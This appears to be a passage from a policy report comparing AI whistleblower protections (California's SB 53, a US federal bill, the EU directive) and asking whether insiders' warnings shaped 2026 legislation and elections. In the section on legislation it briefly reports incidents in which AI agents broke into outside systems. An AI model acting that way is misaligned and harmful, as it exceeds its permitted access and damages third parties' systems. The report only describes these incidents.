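*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* distinguishes between whistleblowers' disclosures to their employer, to a government body and to the public, often through the press. The main laws and proposals protect public disclosures much less readily than the other two kinds.

| | California's SB 53 | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU whistleblower directive |
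|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Bill introduced in May 2025 | Covers breaches of the EU's AI Act from 2 August 2026 |
| People covered | Frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants, among others |
| Concerns covered | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of EU law |
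| Protected audiences | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers | The employer and public authorities, and the public in limited cases |

SB 53 addresses one of the main complaints in the "Right to Warn" letter. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers involve nothing illegal. SB 53 protects people who report a serious enough danger, even if no law has been broken. It also requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

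SB 53's definitions leave out many of the insiders who have spoken up. Contract raters aren't covered, because they usually work for another firm and don't manage catastrophic risks. The law also doesn't specifically protect an employee who talks to a newspaper, as Mills' sources did. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 may well have held jobs that the law covers. But its list of recipients for protected disclosures doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, with which Tomek Korbak was communicating.

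Sayidali and colleagues describe a January 2026 case in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about children. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Cases like this are hard to prove. SB 53 helps because, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Another gap is that SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so concerns about how a chatbot treats children might not qualify.

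The federal bill would cover more people and a wider range of dangers. It was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen it. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new session opens in January 2027, though its supporters could reintroduce it.

The EU's whistleblower directive goes furthest in protecting people who take their concerns to the public, for example when there is an imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act. The concern has to involve a breach of EU law, but ignoring a serious risk could count as a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks. The directive offers little protection to the many OpenAI and Anthropic employees who work in California.

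### Have insiders' warnings changed legislation?

Some of the AI bills in Congress predate Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown, both in September 2026. Those warnings could not have caused the bills, though earlier ones may have contributed. In June, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported on one bill that a safety group said did too little about advanced AI. The bill's suspension of state AI laws could also have removed SB 53's protections unless Congress kept or replaced them. In July, members of both parties proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By mid-September, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) described dozens of AI bills.

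*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes how Coxon's resignation went viral, Amodei published his essay, and companies disclosed new incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. By the end of September, President Trump, who had recently dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax", had signed the White House accord. The warnings may have changed his mind, but so may the incidents, and because everything happened within a few weeks, there is no good way to separate their effects.

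The link is clearer between companies. OpenAI joined Anthropic in a voluntary pledge to slow down, and paused training of its most capable models. In Congress, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and no binding federal law followed the month's public warnings.

Democrats soon offered more proposals. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a framework from the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee for "catastrophic" AI risks, and a House draft that would make it easier to sue developers. The warnings could have influenced the timing, but a comprehensive framework probably takes longer than a few weeks to write.

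Whistleblower law seems the most promising place to look for insiders' influence, because the "Right to Warn" letter made such a specific argument. SB 53 and the federal bill both protect people who report dangers that aren't illegal, as the letter's signatories wanted. The signatories probably helped persuade legislators that AI employees needed protection, but legislators didn't need the letter to think of this remedy. The law protecting federal civil servants has included the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades.

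British experience suggests that legislators may respond to warnings that do not move the public. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures by warning of the risk of extinction. Yet the government's AI bill has stalled, so even open support from politicians does not guarantee a law.

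### Did they affect the November 2026 elections?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but there is no good evidence that insiders' warnings helped them. Mills' report came out three weeks after the vote, and voters were unhappy about AI well before September. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) cited a poll in March in which only 26% viewed AI positively. Bleak predictions from executives such as Altman may have contributed, but so may rising electricity bills. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a surge of bipartisan discontent with AI companies, while the public still ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI.

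Many voters may not have heard the warnings. Most of Engagious' participants didn't know about the Hugging Face break-in in August, although it was one of the year's biggest AI stories. Suppose 20% of voters in a district had heard about Coxon's resignation, and 2% of those switched from one candidate to the other because of it. Then 0.4% of all voters would have switched, which would change the margin by 0.8 percentage points. That could decide a very close race but not many others.

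AI companies' money is easier to trace. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a $125 million political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and a $20 million donation from Anthropic to a group opposing it. These sums show that companies were trying to influence politics, but not how many votes they changed. To measure the effect of warnings, researchers would have needed to ask the same voters, before and after September, what they had heard about AI and how they planned to vote.
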